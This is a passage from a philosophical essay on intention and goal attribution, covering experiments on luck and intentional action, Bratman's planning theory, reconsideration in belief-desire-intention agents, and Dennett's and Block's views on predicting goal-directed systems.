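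The average was 4.88 when Liz knew what the buttons did and 2.91 when she didn't. It was 4.65 when the machine worked and 3.14 when it made a mistake, and the mistake lowered the average more when Liz knew what the buttons did. But the mistake happened after she pressed the button, so it couldn't have changed what she wanted or intended. So people who won't call a lucky success intentional may still be willing to accept that the person intended it.

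Quillien explains the ratings by building on *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021). On this account, people call an outcome intentional to the extent that the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. A cause is strong if the outcome would not have happened without it, and if it would still have produced the outcome had the background been slightly different. When lightning starts a forest fire, the fire also needs oxygen, but people think of the oxygen as a weaker cause because it would not have led to a fire without the lightning. Similarly, the archer's desire to hit the bull's-eye is a weak cause because the same desire would have ended in a miss if the wind or the angle of her arm had been slightly different.

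Across the twelve conditions in the three experiments, average ratings of intentionality correlated at 0.98 with average ratings of whether the outcome happened because the agent wanted it. They correlated at 0.82 with ratings of whether the agent knew how to bring the outcome about. This is good evidence that judgments of intentionality and causation go together, but weaker evidence that one produces the other. Quillien estimates that causal judgments account for only about half of the effect of luck.

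The agent's own confidence seems to matter less than the real odds. In a story that Mele and Fiery Cushman used in 2007, an excellent bowler called Earl believes that the pins are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. The pins are actually wooden, and he knocks them down easily. Most participants said that he did it intentionally. This supports Davidson's view that the writer can make the copies intentionally without believing that they are coming out. But Earl bowls very well, so his case doesn't show that a writer with no ability would also make them intentionally.

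Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, studied stories about people who succeed because their beliefs happen to work out. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He thinks it was Ed and emails what he thinks is Ed's address. But Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his two mistakes cancel out and the message reaches the right person. In another, a desert guide leads her group towards a mirage and finds a real pool that she could not have seen from a distance. In a third, a spy who must send a signal at exactly 4pm relies on a clock that, unknown to her, stopped at 4pm the day before. In a fourth, Alvin hates cruises and wants to avoid winning one in a lottery.

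Each story had an ordinary version in which the agent's beliefs were sound. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that the agent had acted intentionally.

| Story | Participants | Ordinary version | Lucky version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the right person, and two similar stories | 478 | 43.1 | −9.8 |
| Losing a lottery | 157 | 43.7 | 2.1 |
| Leading a group to water | 159 | 28.3 | −10.8 |
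| Sending a signal at 4pm | 157 | 44.2 | 13.9 |
| The same story, slightly reworded | 158 | 46.4 | 11.5 |

Pavese and colleagues conclude that knowing how to achieve one's end is part of what makes an action intentional. Shepherd's account can explain some of the same results without requiring knowledge, since walking towards mirages is not a reliable way to find water and a stopped clock is not a reliable way to tell the time. Shepherd also describes a high jumper who always sees the bar as higher than it is. This false belief makes her jump harder and clear the bar more reliably, and it would be strange to deny that she clears it intentionally.

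The lottery case is harder for Shepherd to explain. In the lucky version, Alvin picks one number out of a million in a fair draw, so his chance of losing is 99.9999 percent. In the ordinary version, he knows which number the head of the company has rigged the draw for, and he picks a different one. His chance of losing rises by only one in a million, but the average rating rises by more than 41 points, so participants can't have been responding only to his success rate.

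They may have been responding to whether his wish to lose made any difference. He would almost certainly have lost the fair draw even if he had badly wanted a cruise, but in the rigged draw he could have picked the winning number and chose not to. Quillien's account would explain the ratings this way, and the ratings also fit Mele and Moser's view that Mike did not avoid the double six intentionally. If this is right, even near-perfect reliability is not enough to make a success intentional, because the success must also depend on the agent.

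### When the outcome is a death

The experiments suggest that people demand less reliability when something serious is at stake. Defenders of Step 1 might expect the opposite, because the step is only about intentions in a morally relevant sense.

In another of Quillien's experiments, 198 participants read four stories that Joshua Knobe had published in 2003. Jake fires a rifle either at a bull's-eye in a contest or at his aunt, whose money he hopes to inherit. He is either an expert or a poor shot whose hand slips, and in all four stories he hits the target. Participants rated the hit as more intentional when Jake was an expert (6.65 out of 7 on average) than when he was a poor shot (5.19). They also rated killing the aunt as more intentional (6.51) than hitting the bull's-eye (5.34), and his lack of skill made less difference when he killed her. Quillien notes that part of this may be because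 a person is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

A further 673 people read one of two stories in which chance decides the outcome. In one, Sally is on a game show and presses a button that draws a ball at random from a container with many purple balls and a few green ones. She gets a green ball, which wins her a car. In the other, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random. The arrow goes down the path where Bill is and kills him. Readers gave an average rating of 2.70 to the claim that Sally intentionally won the car and 6.01 to the claim that Joan intentionally killed Bill, even though Joan's method fails nine times in ten.

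Other participants gave an average rating of only 2.62 when asked whether Joan intentionally made the arrow go down path eight, even though Bill could die only if it did. Quillien's account may explain this low rating. If Joan had not wanted to kill Bill, she would not have pulled the lever and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and it might have gone down path eight anyway. The account fits Sally's case less well, because participants rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, but no more a result of what she wanted.

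Good outcomes can have a similar effect. Quillien cites a 2005 story by Thomas Nadelhoffer in which someone prevents a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit password. If every combination was equally likely, the guess had a one in ten billion chance of being right, yet participants judged that the person prevented the explosion intentionally.

A killing and a game show differ in more than morality, so it is hard to say how much of the shift is due to morality. Still, people were most willing to overlook bad odds when the most was at stake, which is the opposite of what we would expect from step 1.

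Shepherd points out that we can blame people for what they knowingly cause as well as for what they intentionally do, and the law likewise has several grades of intent. In an example of Gilbert Harman's, a sniper shoots at a soldier, knowing that the noise will alert the enemy. Alerting the enemy is not part of the sniper's plan, so on Shepherd's account the sniper does not do it intentionally, but we can still blame the sniper for it. We can also blame people for failed attempts. Joan would still have tried to kill Bill if her arrow had gone down an empty path.

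### The archer's intention

If the archer shoots unreliably, her success may not be intentional, but she already intended to hit the target before she released the string. Whether she has that intention seems to depend little on how well she shoots. Pavese and colleagues say there is "no denying" that a novice may intend to hit the bull's-eye. They call it commonplace in the philosophy of action that someone can intend to do something, succeed because of that intention, and still not have done it intentionally.

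Some philosophers disagree. Small and Juan Piñeros Glasscock hold that an agent without enough control over doing something merely aspires to do it and does not intend to. Of these views, theirs is the closest to step 1, and ordinary speech gives it some support. As Kirley remarks, it would be odd to say that you intend to win the jackpot on your next pull of a slot machine. Shepherd and Carter reject the view because people can apparently sometimes intend even the impossible, though they acknowledge that this claim is controversial.

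Practice gives a better reason to doubt that intending requires a certain level of control. Suppose the archer trains for months, until she hits the bull's-eye with one arrow in three. If intending requires enough control, then at some point during her training she stopped aspiring to hit it and began to intend to. That change could be gradual. But since the first day she has been choosing her stance and adjusting her aim to hit the bull's-eye, and correcting herself when she misses. She now succeeds more often, but she is still trying to do the same thing. Intending may also require sticking to a plan despite second thoughts, but a person can do that even when the plan keeps failing.

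Even if Small and Piñeros Glasscock are right, an archer on her first day still intends to draw the bow and shoot at the target, because she can do both. On their view, she would lack only her more ambitious intentions. A being would have no intentions at all only if it lacked control over even its simplest actions.

Shepherd does set a minimum for having a plan: the system must be able to bring about at least some part of it in at least some circumstances. If a representation of behaviour never helped to produce that behaviour, there would be little reason to call it a plan. This minimum is far below reliability, because a system can meet it even if it always plans more than it can achieve. The archer would have met it even if her first arrow had missed, because she drew the bow and shot at the target as she had planned.

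## How long an intention must hold

One reason to think the archer intended to hit the bull's-eye is that she kept trying. If she had put the bow down after one arrow, picked up a tennis racket and then gone to look at the ducks, an onlooker might doubt that she had meant to do any of these things. Step 2 of the argument is the stronger claim that a being has intentions only if it has a stable mind that lasts over time. This requires both that the intention hold for a while and that one mind last to hold it. Bratman's planning theory is the best-developed case for the first requirement.

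### Why settle things in advance

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide everything at the last moment. His first answer is that thinking takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) add that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the agent's starting assumptions. Bratman's second answer is that people have to coordinate with one another and with themselves at other times.

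Bratman gives the example of his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan is partial at first, because he hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport, and he has to decide before it is too late. He has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine because his plans have to be consistent. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he can weigh speed and comfort against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one when he sees that it is six.

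All this depends on his sticking to his earlier decisions. If he might drop the meeting with his friend at any moment, he could not use it to rule out the limousine. If he kept reopening the question of whether to fly on Sunday, the time he spent comparing cabs and buses would be wasted, and his spouse, who plans to meet him when he arrives, could not rely on his being there. Michael argues more generally in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* that commitments make people's behaviour predictable and so make others willing to rely on them. But the spouse needs only outcome predictability, since meeting him doesn't depend on whether he took the cab or the bus.

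### Stability without rigidity

Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention, but he wants it to be reasonable. If he intends to fly on Sunday and learns that he can't, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend to do something he believes he can't do. If he learns of a further reason to fly on Sunday, he doesn't need to reconsider. Cases between these two are harder, such as when he has chosen a play over a piano concert and, approaching the theatre, learns that a string quartet is also playing nearby.

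Suppose too that he would enjoy the quartet slightly more. If he stopped to think, he would change his mind. But he would then have to check whether there were seats left and decide what to do about the friends he was meeting after the play. If this trouble would outweigh the extra enjoyment, he does better to walk into the theatre without thinking about it. So it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have abandoned if one had thought again. Davidson took a different view, comparing an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one knows now. Bratman thinks this comparison encourages us to overlook the reasons for sticking to a plan after our knowledge has changed.

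Nobody can work out each time whether reconsidering is worthwhile, because working that out also takes deliberation. People mostly rely on habits that determine which news makes them think again. Bratman says not reconsidering is reasonable if it results from a habit that serves the person well enough in the long run. For example, someone who rethinks a lunch date whenever something better turns up may avoid some dull lunches, but friends will become less willing to make plans with them. Such habits also matter to people working alone. The early sacrifices of writing a book are easier to justify if you know you won't treat every setback as an excuse to stop.

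### Drinking the toxin

If a habit is justified by its good results, it is unclear why anyone should follow it when it is clearly about to produce a bad one. J. J. C. Smart raised this problem for moral theories that justify rules by their consequences, and Bratman accepts that it also applies to his own view. He answers that the habit no longer applies once it is obvious to you that changing course would be better, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering. He makes an exception for people who have reason to distrust their own judgment, such as a man who has given up drinking and suddenly thinks he should have a whisky.

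Edward McClennen thinks people should sometimes be firmer than this, and uses a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. In McClennen's version, a machine checks at midnight whether you have the intention and can carry it out. If you pass, you are paid in the morning. By the afternoon you will have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin, so you won't drink it if you are rational in Bratman's sense. The machine can detect this at midnight, so you don't get the money.

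McClennen's solution is to be "resolute", which means forming the plan to drink the toxin and then drinking it. A resolute person gets a million dollars and is ill for an afternoon. McClennen argues that Bratman should approve, because Bratman defends stable habits partly by the benefits of coordination, and a resolute person coordinates with their future self. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it would be obviously silly to drink, and his account doesn't require anyone to follow a habit when that is obvious. But he suggests that McClennen's approach may suit machines, because an engineer can give a program whichever strategy works best in the long run, even if the program couldn't justify every use of it to itself.

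The two philosophers disagree about how firmly a rational agent should hold to its plans. Someone less firm than either recommends is fickle, but fickle people still intend to do things. Step 2 depends on a much stronger claim, that below some level of firmness there is no intention at all.

Stability may also need less explanation than Bratman gives it. Any system whose thinking takes time has to schedule it, and it leaves other questions alone while it works on one. An intention may then persist just because nothing has reopened the question. If so, limits on thinking produce some stability even without good habits of reconsideration. This would also weaken Bratman's contrast between people and machines, because people can't override all their rules of reasoning by reflecting on them either. But scheduling doesn't so easily explain why a man who has given up drinking still refuses whisky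 when its presence reopens the question.

### Changing plans in an unstable world

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's theory gives too much weight to keeping existing intentions. Bratman deliberately set aside cases in which people drop an intention without reconsidering it, as someone due to play bridge might do in an earthquake. Makowski says that smaller disruptions of this kind are common, especially in travel, business and politics, so planners need a second norm, plasticity, which is a readiness to modify a plan in response to new information about the circumstances.

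Makowski gives the example of a traveller who has partly planned a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. When a tsunami floods the area, the traveller starts planning a visit to Singapore instead. In another example, a businessman named Mark is so committed to merging his company with a similar one that he considers no alternative. He spends money on advertising and prepares his staff for the merger. Then the other company finds a better opportunity and withdraws, and Mark's company suffers huge losses.

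The traveller presumably does think again about Japan, so Bratman's account may cover this case. Still, someone who looked only at the destination would see an abandoned intention and miss the larger plan, whose aim stayed the same. Mark's intention was more stable than the traveller's, but he would have planned better if it had been less stable.

### Expecting to do what you intend

Gilbert Harman and David Velleman connect intention with predictability more directly, holding that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Velleman thinks an intention is a kind of self-prediction. It tends to come true because people want to make sense of what they do, and so are inclined to do what they expect of themselves. If they are right, a being that couldn't form expectations about its own behavior couldn't have intentions.

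The view that intending to do something involves believing you will do it explains how people can plan around their intentions. Bratman can tell his spouse when he will land, and plan the rest of his evening around that, because he believes he will be on the plane. The view also explains why it is irrational to intend to be in two cities at once, since that would involve believing you will be in both.

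The main objection is that people can intend to do things without being confident that they will. Davidson's writer intends to make carbon copies but doubts whether they are coming out. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that once he is on his bicycle he may go into "automatic pilot" and ride past without even trying to stop. He doesn't believe that he will stop, or that he won't. If he sticks a note to the handlebars to remind himself, the note makes sense only because he has already decided to stop.

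Saying that the cyclist merely intends to try to stop doesn't help the belief view, because if he forgets, he won't try either. It seems better to separate the commitment to stop from the prediction that he will. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) does this in a formal theory. Its "weak" intention is a commitment to bring about something that the agent only has to think is possible. A "strong" intention adds a plan that the agent believes it is now carrying out successfully. The cyclist has a weak intention all afternoon and acquires a strong one if he remembers to brake.

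### Until it is done or impossible

Creel and colleagues were repairing a theory that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published in 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to specify how an agent is committed to its goals by stating when it can drop them. Their central idea is the persistent goal. In a shortened version of the notation that Creel and colleagues use, the definition is:

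P(φ) ≡ C(Lφ) ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ [(B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ)) before ¬C(Lφ)]

Here P(φ) is the persistent goal of bringing about an outcome φ, such as an agent, Ana, being inside her flat this evening. C marks what Ana has chosen, B marks what she believes, and Lφ means that φ isn't true now but will be later. The signs ∧, ∨, ¬ and □ mean "and", "or", "not" and "always", so □¬φ means that φ will never be true. The first part of the formula means that Ana has chosen that φ will become true later. The second means that she believes it isn't true yet. The last means that before Ana gives up her choice, she must come to believe either that she is inside or that she will never get in.

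Suppose Ana has locked herself out. She tries the front door, goes round to the back, pulls at a window, rings a neighbour who once had a spare key, looks under some flowerpots, and returns to the window with a coat hanger. In ten minutes she has started and abandoned several approaches, and a passer-by could not have guessed the next one. But she never believed that she was inside or that getting in was impossible, so her persistent goal has not changed. She could roll a die to decide what to try next, and the definition would still apply, because it doesn't restrict how an agent pursues its goal. In the theory of Creel and colleagues, too, an agent may freely change its mind about which action will work while staying committed to the outcome.

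The definition is too strict in one respect. Suppose a friend rings to offer Ana a bed for the night. She gives up on the flat, though she doesn't believe that she is inside or that getting in is impossible. According to the definition, she never had a persistent goal of getting in, even though she tried hard to do so. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent that fits the strict definition as "fanatically" committed. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativised commitment, which the agent can drop when its reason for the goal disappears. If Ana wanted to get in only because she had nowhere else to sleep, she can accept her friend's offer and still have been committed until then.

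In another respect, the definition requires very little. Ana's goal has to last only as long as her beliefs support it, and those beliefs can be unstable. If she decided every two minutes that getting in was impossible, and then changed her mind, she could satisfy the definition with a series of short-lived goals. Munindar Singh also showed that, under the original theory's assumptions, a persistent goal could be guaranteed to come true even if the agent never acted on it. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

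### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman's theory also inspired belief-desire-intention software. In the version Schut and Wooldridge describe in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), the program takes in new information, updates its beliefs, and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it lists its options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer works. Either way, it then carries out the next action in its plan and starts again. Programmers can set how often it reconsiders, so they can measure how much stability is useful.

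In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested them in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by dealing with them in time. Schut and Wooldridge later used a similar design in which the agent only had to reach the holes. Their grid was 20 squares wide, and they ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each condition. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

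When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds and the cautious agent did better in fast-changing ones. The cautious agent overtook the bold one at a "dynamism" of about 28, meaning the world took about 28 steps for each step of the agent. Each hole existed for 240 to 960 of the world's steps, so at this speed it lasted only about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves. A bold agent would often have been walking towards a hole that had already disappeared.

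Planning time slows the cautious agent most. If making a plan takes four time steps, a bold agent, which plans once, needs 4 + 10 = 14 time steps to reach a hole ten squares away. A cautious agent makes a new plan before each move, so it needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50.

Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. It estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated, divides the average distance to a square on the grid by that number, and reconsiders if the result is less than the distance to its current target. With an average distance of 10 and a target 4 squares away, it would carry on if it expected two new holes (10/2 = 5) and reconsider if it expected three (10/3 ≈ 3.3). When planning took no time, it beat both other agents at every speed of change in the grid. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the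 bold agent but made far fewer moves.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's work in a more complex Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could choose between different kinds of task. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one by a statistically significant margin at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, because there was less time to think. At still higher rates the advantage shrank, because missed opportunities lowered the score more, but it never became a disadvantage. This may be partly because Pollack's strategy let sufficiently important new options interrupt a plan, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never replanned halfway.

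So how much stability helps an agent depends on its world and on how long it takes to think. For step 2, the most interesting agent is the cautious one. It has no resistance to reconsideration, so by Bratman's definition it arguably has no intentions. But suppose the nearest hole is five squares away. The agent chooses it and takes a step, so the hole is now four squares away. When the agent reconsiders, it chooses that hole or another equally near, and takes another step. Unless the holes disappear, it will reach one in five moves. It reliably gets to holes because it applies the same standard each time, even though it doesn't hold on to earlier decisions.

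People do seem to stick to their intentions. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had participants play navigation games in which they could steer towards either of two equally desirable destinations. Across four experiments, people tended to stick with the destination they had started towards, even when the game pushed them off course and the other one became the better choice. Agents programmed to act purely on their current desires did not persevere in this way. This suggests that Bratman is describing something real about human beings, and that a system can steer towards a destination without such perseverance.

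### An intention that lasts a second

Bratman's theory concerns "planning agents like us", who have limited time to think and a great need to coordinate. In other work he treats planning agents as one kind of agent that acts for a purpose and allows that there are others. The dog that wanted the sausage could be one of these others.

Even planners do many things without planning them. Suppose a glass slides off the table and you catch it half a second later. John Searle distinguishes a prior intention, formed before acting, from an intention in action, which is part of the act. The catch may involve only the second. Your intention has to guide your hand until it closes on the glass, but it doesn't have to resist reconsideration, because you have no time to reconsider. Perhaps it would have resisted if you had had time, but it is hard to see why the catch should count as intentional only if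 that is true.

Intentions in slower cases don't seem to need much resistance to change either. In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) describes someone idly doodling in a coffee shop. If a stranger interrupts to ask the time, the doodler answers and goes back to the drawing. But the doodler would stop for almost any reason to do something else, such as the arrival of a pleasant neighbour. Alonso says that the doodler does intend to doodle, and concludes that intention as such is less stable than philosophers usually think. Philosophers often have in mind a stronger kind of commitment, in which the person also endorses reasons for carrying on.

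How long an intention has to last depends on what it is for. Suppose that in each minute an agent has a 1 percent chance of dropping whatever it intends, for no good reason. The chance that an intention survives for t minutes is

0.99ᵗ

This agent's intention to boil an egg for five minutes survives 95 percent of the time. An intention to spend two hours repairing a bicycle survives about 30 percent of the time, and one that takes an eight-hour day survives less than 1 percent of the time. The agent can therefore intend to boil an egg and will usually do it, but nobody should rely on it to write a book or meet them at an airport on Sunday.

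## Whether attributing a goal is a way of predicting

A wife who drives to the airport on Sunday to meet her husband can predict that he will be there because she knows what he intends. Interpretationists hold that having a goal is nothing more than behaving in ways that the goal explains and predicts. This goes further than the natural thought that the intention comes first and merely makes the prediction possible. On the interpretationist view, a system whose behaviour defeated every attempt to attribute a goal would have none. Interpretationism is therefore the best support for step 5 of the argument, that a chaotic system has no goals.

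### Three ways to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and the predictor has to return to the physical stance.

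Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, given its needs. They then predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a woman answers the phone in her kitchen, repeats that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who makes the same prediction from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The eavesdropper knows nothing about the junction and couldn't say which shop the husband will choose.

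Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires consists in being "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. His examples are less demanding than that phrase suggests. From this stance, we can't predict which shares a trader will buy, but we may be able to predict that she won't buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, we can narrow the moves worth considering to perhaps half a dozen. *Intentional Systems* (1971), an earlier statement of the theory, required only that attributing beliefs and desires "at least sometimes" explain and predict what a system does.

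The same is true of a chatbot's wording. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and then that he had not been in Rome on his wedding day. From the design stance, one can predict only that the reply will be appropriate. To predict a "no", one has to treat the question as meaning something to the system. The "no" would still be a good prediction if random sampling changed all the other words in the reply.

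### A bar code with noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six printed frames to show how much error a pattern can contain and still be recognizable. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, ten white, ten black and so on along each row, making five black bars, and added random errors. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, reports that the noise ranges from 1 percent in the cleanest frame to 50 percent in the worst. In the two frames with 25 percent noise, the bars are speckled but easy to see, while nobody could tell the frame with 50 percent noise from a random scatter of dots.

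Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every dot. The full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. "Bar code, except for dots 57, 88..." is much shorter when there are few exceptions. If a noise rate of p means that each dot independently has a chance p of being the wrong colour, information theory gives the average number of bits that the best possible list of exceptions needs:

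900 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Noise | Dots that break the pattern | Bits needed for the exceptions | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 25 percent noise, then, someone who predicts each dot from the bar code will be wrong 225 times, but the pattern is still real and useful. Dennett often explains this in terms of betting. A person who bet £1 at even odds on each dot would finish about £450 ahead. At 50 percent noise, the same person would only break even.

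The pattern can fail the test before the noise reaches 50 percent, because stating the bar code also takes some bits. If that takes 50 bits, the description stops being shorter than the full list at about 36 percent noise. This limit is higher in a larger frame. At 49 percent noise, the bar code saves about a quarter of a bit in 900 dots and about 290 bits in a million. A very noisy pattern can therefore pass the test in a long record even if it fails in a short one, so a brief look at an erratic system can't establish that it has no goal.

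On this test, interpretationism supports step 5 only for a system so noisy that attributing goals to it never helps predict what it does. Ana, who locked herself out of her flat, is far more predictable than that. Her next move was hard to guess, but if we assume she wants to get in, we can rule out most of what she could be doing and predict that she will stop trying once she is inside.

### Rational, but under no strict laws

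Donald Davidson, who described the writer with the carbon copies, was also an interpretationist. He held that nobody can attribute beliefs and desires one at a time. Suppose a man opens an umbrella on a cloudless day. He may want shade, expect rain, or be checking the umbrella for holes. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to see which fits best with everything else the man says and does, and has to assume that he is largely consistent and right about his surroundings. Without this assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity, an observer could explain any action with any desire by adding a strange enough belief.

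Davidson also argued, in "Mental Events" (1970), that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, predict mental events. "A thirsty woman who believes there is water in the fridge will go to the fridge" has many exceptions, since she may be on the phone or saving the last bottle for a guest. Nobody could list them all in terms of beliefs and desires, because she may also faint, which her beliefs and desires don't explain. Davidson's deeper reason is that we attribute beliefs and desires by a standard of rationality that has no place in physics. If the woman ignores the fridge, we may decide that she wasn't thirsty after all, because that makes the best sense of her.

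The two claims are compatible because useful prediction doesn't require strict laws. A bettor can still make money from the bar code rule with 25 percent noise, even though nobody can list its exceptions in advance. A rational person can also be hard to predict, since she changes course when she learns something the observer may not know. The principle of charity does rule out attributing goals to a being whose words and movements fit together in no sensible way. But that is far worse than fickleness, because an archer who suddenly decides to play tennis still acts sensibly given her new goal, for example by looking for a racket.

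Davidson compared rival interpretations of one person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can differ more seriously. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. They mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may do just as well overall, because Brown is wrong on other occasions. Each puts his own failures down to noise. Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and desires.

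This is hard to accept about something as grave as Ella's decision, and it is probably the biggest drawback of his view. But it doesn't support step 5, because both interpreters attribute goals to Ella and both predict far better than chance.

### Predictable things without goals

On Dennett's view, being predictable is not enough for having goals. Attributing beliefs and desires to a thing must also improve our predictions of it. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and one would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett rejects this attribution because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the beliefs and desires are invented to fit. Nor are beliefs and desires needed to predict a rock on a slope, where physics is enough, or an alarm clock, where it is enough to know what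 the clock is for.

Robert Nozick objected that this makes goals depend on the observer. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would gain nothing from the intentional stance, so to them people would have no more goals than a lectern does. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless different finger movements, and the effect on the market is the same. A Martian who calculates each movement separately doesn't see what they have in common. Dennett's reply seems right, since a pattern of bars in an image made of dots is there even if someone prefers to describe the image by listing every dot.

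It also makes the thermostat harder to exclude. Dennett allows it a few very thin beliefs and desires. They aren't really about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. A system with richer senses and more ways of acting would be harder to use for another job, so its beliefs would be more specific. He sees no point between thermostats and people at which real beliefs begin.

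In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that poses a harder problem. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. They might write its replies in the character of Block's Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that start with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for strings that start with all three sentences, and so on. It would talk as sensibly as Aunt Bertha for the whole hour. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

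Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also works for goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha finds the questions silly and wants to go home. A judge who attributed this desire to the machine would predict the gist of its replies very well, and would have no other practical way to predict it. By Dennett's test, the machine wants to go home. But it only looks up sentences that people wrote, and it seems far more natural to say that it wants nothing. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. This reply works only if the machine's conversation is flawed, and the programmers could presumably correct any flaw that someone pointed out.

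A better defence is that no such machine could exist. Block considers rough figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which give (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every possible machine, including impractical ones. That is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence, but for machines that somebody could actually build, the numbers support Dennett's view. He points out that even a small increase in what a system must handle can enormously increase its internal complexity. A finite system that copes with as much variety as a person does can't have stored every answer, so it must have some compact way of working answers out. Predicting a system successfully across a wide range of situations is therefore good evidence that it has the organisation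 Block's machine lacks.

### Goals that never reach action

A paralysed man who wants a drink makes no movement that an observer could predict from his thirst. Block deals with such cases by distinguishing a disposition, which is what a system will do in given circumstances, from a capacity, which is what it would do if certain internal conditions also held. The man has the capacity to reach for a glass, in this sense, because he would do so if his muscles worked. Interpretationists can give the same answer, and Frankish notes that they can also count thoughts and feelings among the responses they interpret.

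Other desires don't lead to action because something opposes them. A man might want to phone his estranged sister but be too frightened every evening to do it. An observer who knew only about the desire would wrongly predict a call each evening, but one who also knew about the fear would predict correctly. As Block recounts, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made a similar point against behaviourists. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take one if he thinks it is a joke made of axle grease, or if he would hate to owe the favour. No one can predict behaviour from a desire alone, so interpretationists can attribute a desire that rarely leads to action if the person's attitudes together allow good predictions. The man who is afraid to phone still keeps his sister's number, asks his cousins about her, and would probably answer if she rang.

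The next case is harder for them. Suppose a nerve fault scrambles every signal between a woman's brain and her muscles, so that her movements and sounds are random whatever she tries to do. She wants to leave the room and has worked out where the door is. From outside, she is like the frame with 50 percent noise, but it would be very odd to say that she stopped wanting to leave when the fault began.

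An interpretationist can reply that she would walk to the door if a surgeon repaired the fault. She would, but nothing in her present behaviour supports that prediction. Her limbs would move in the same way if a random-number generator were driving them, but because of the difference inside her, repairing her nerves would not then send her to the door.

### Goals as inner states

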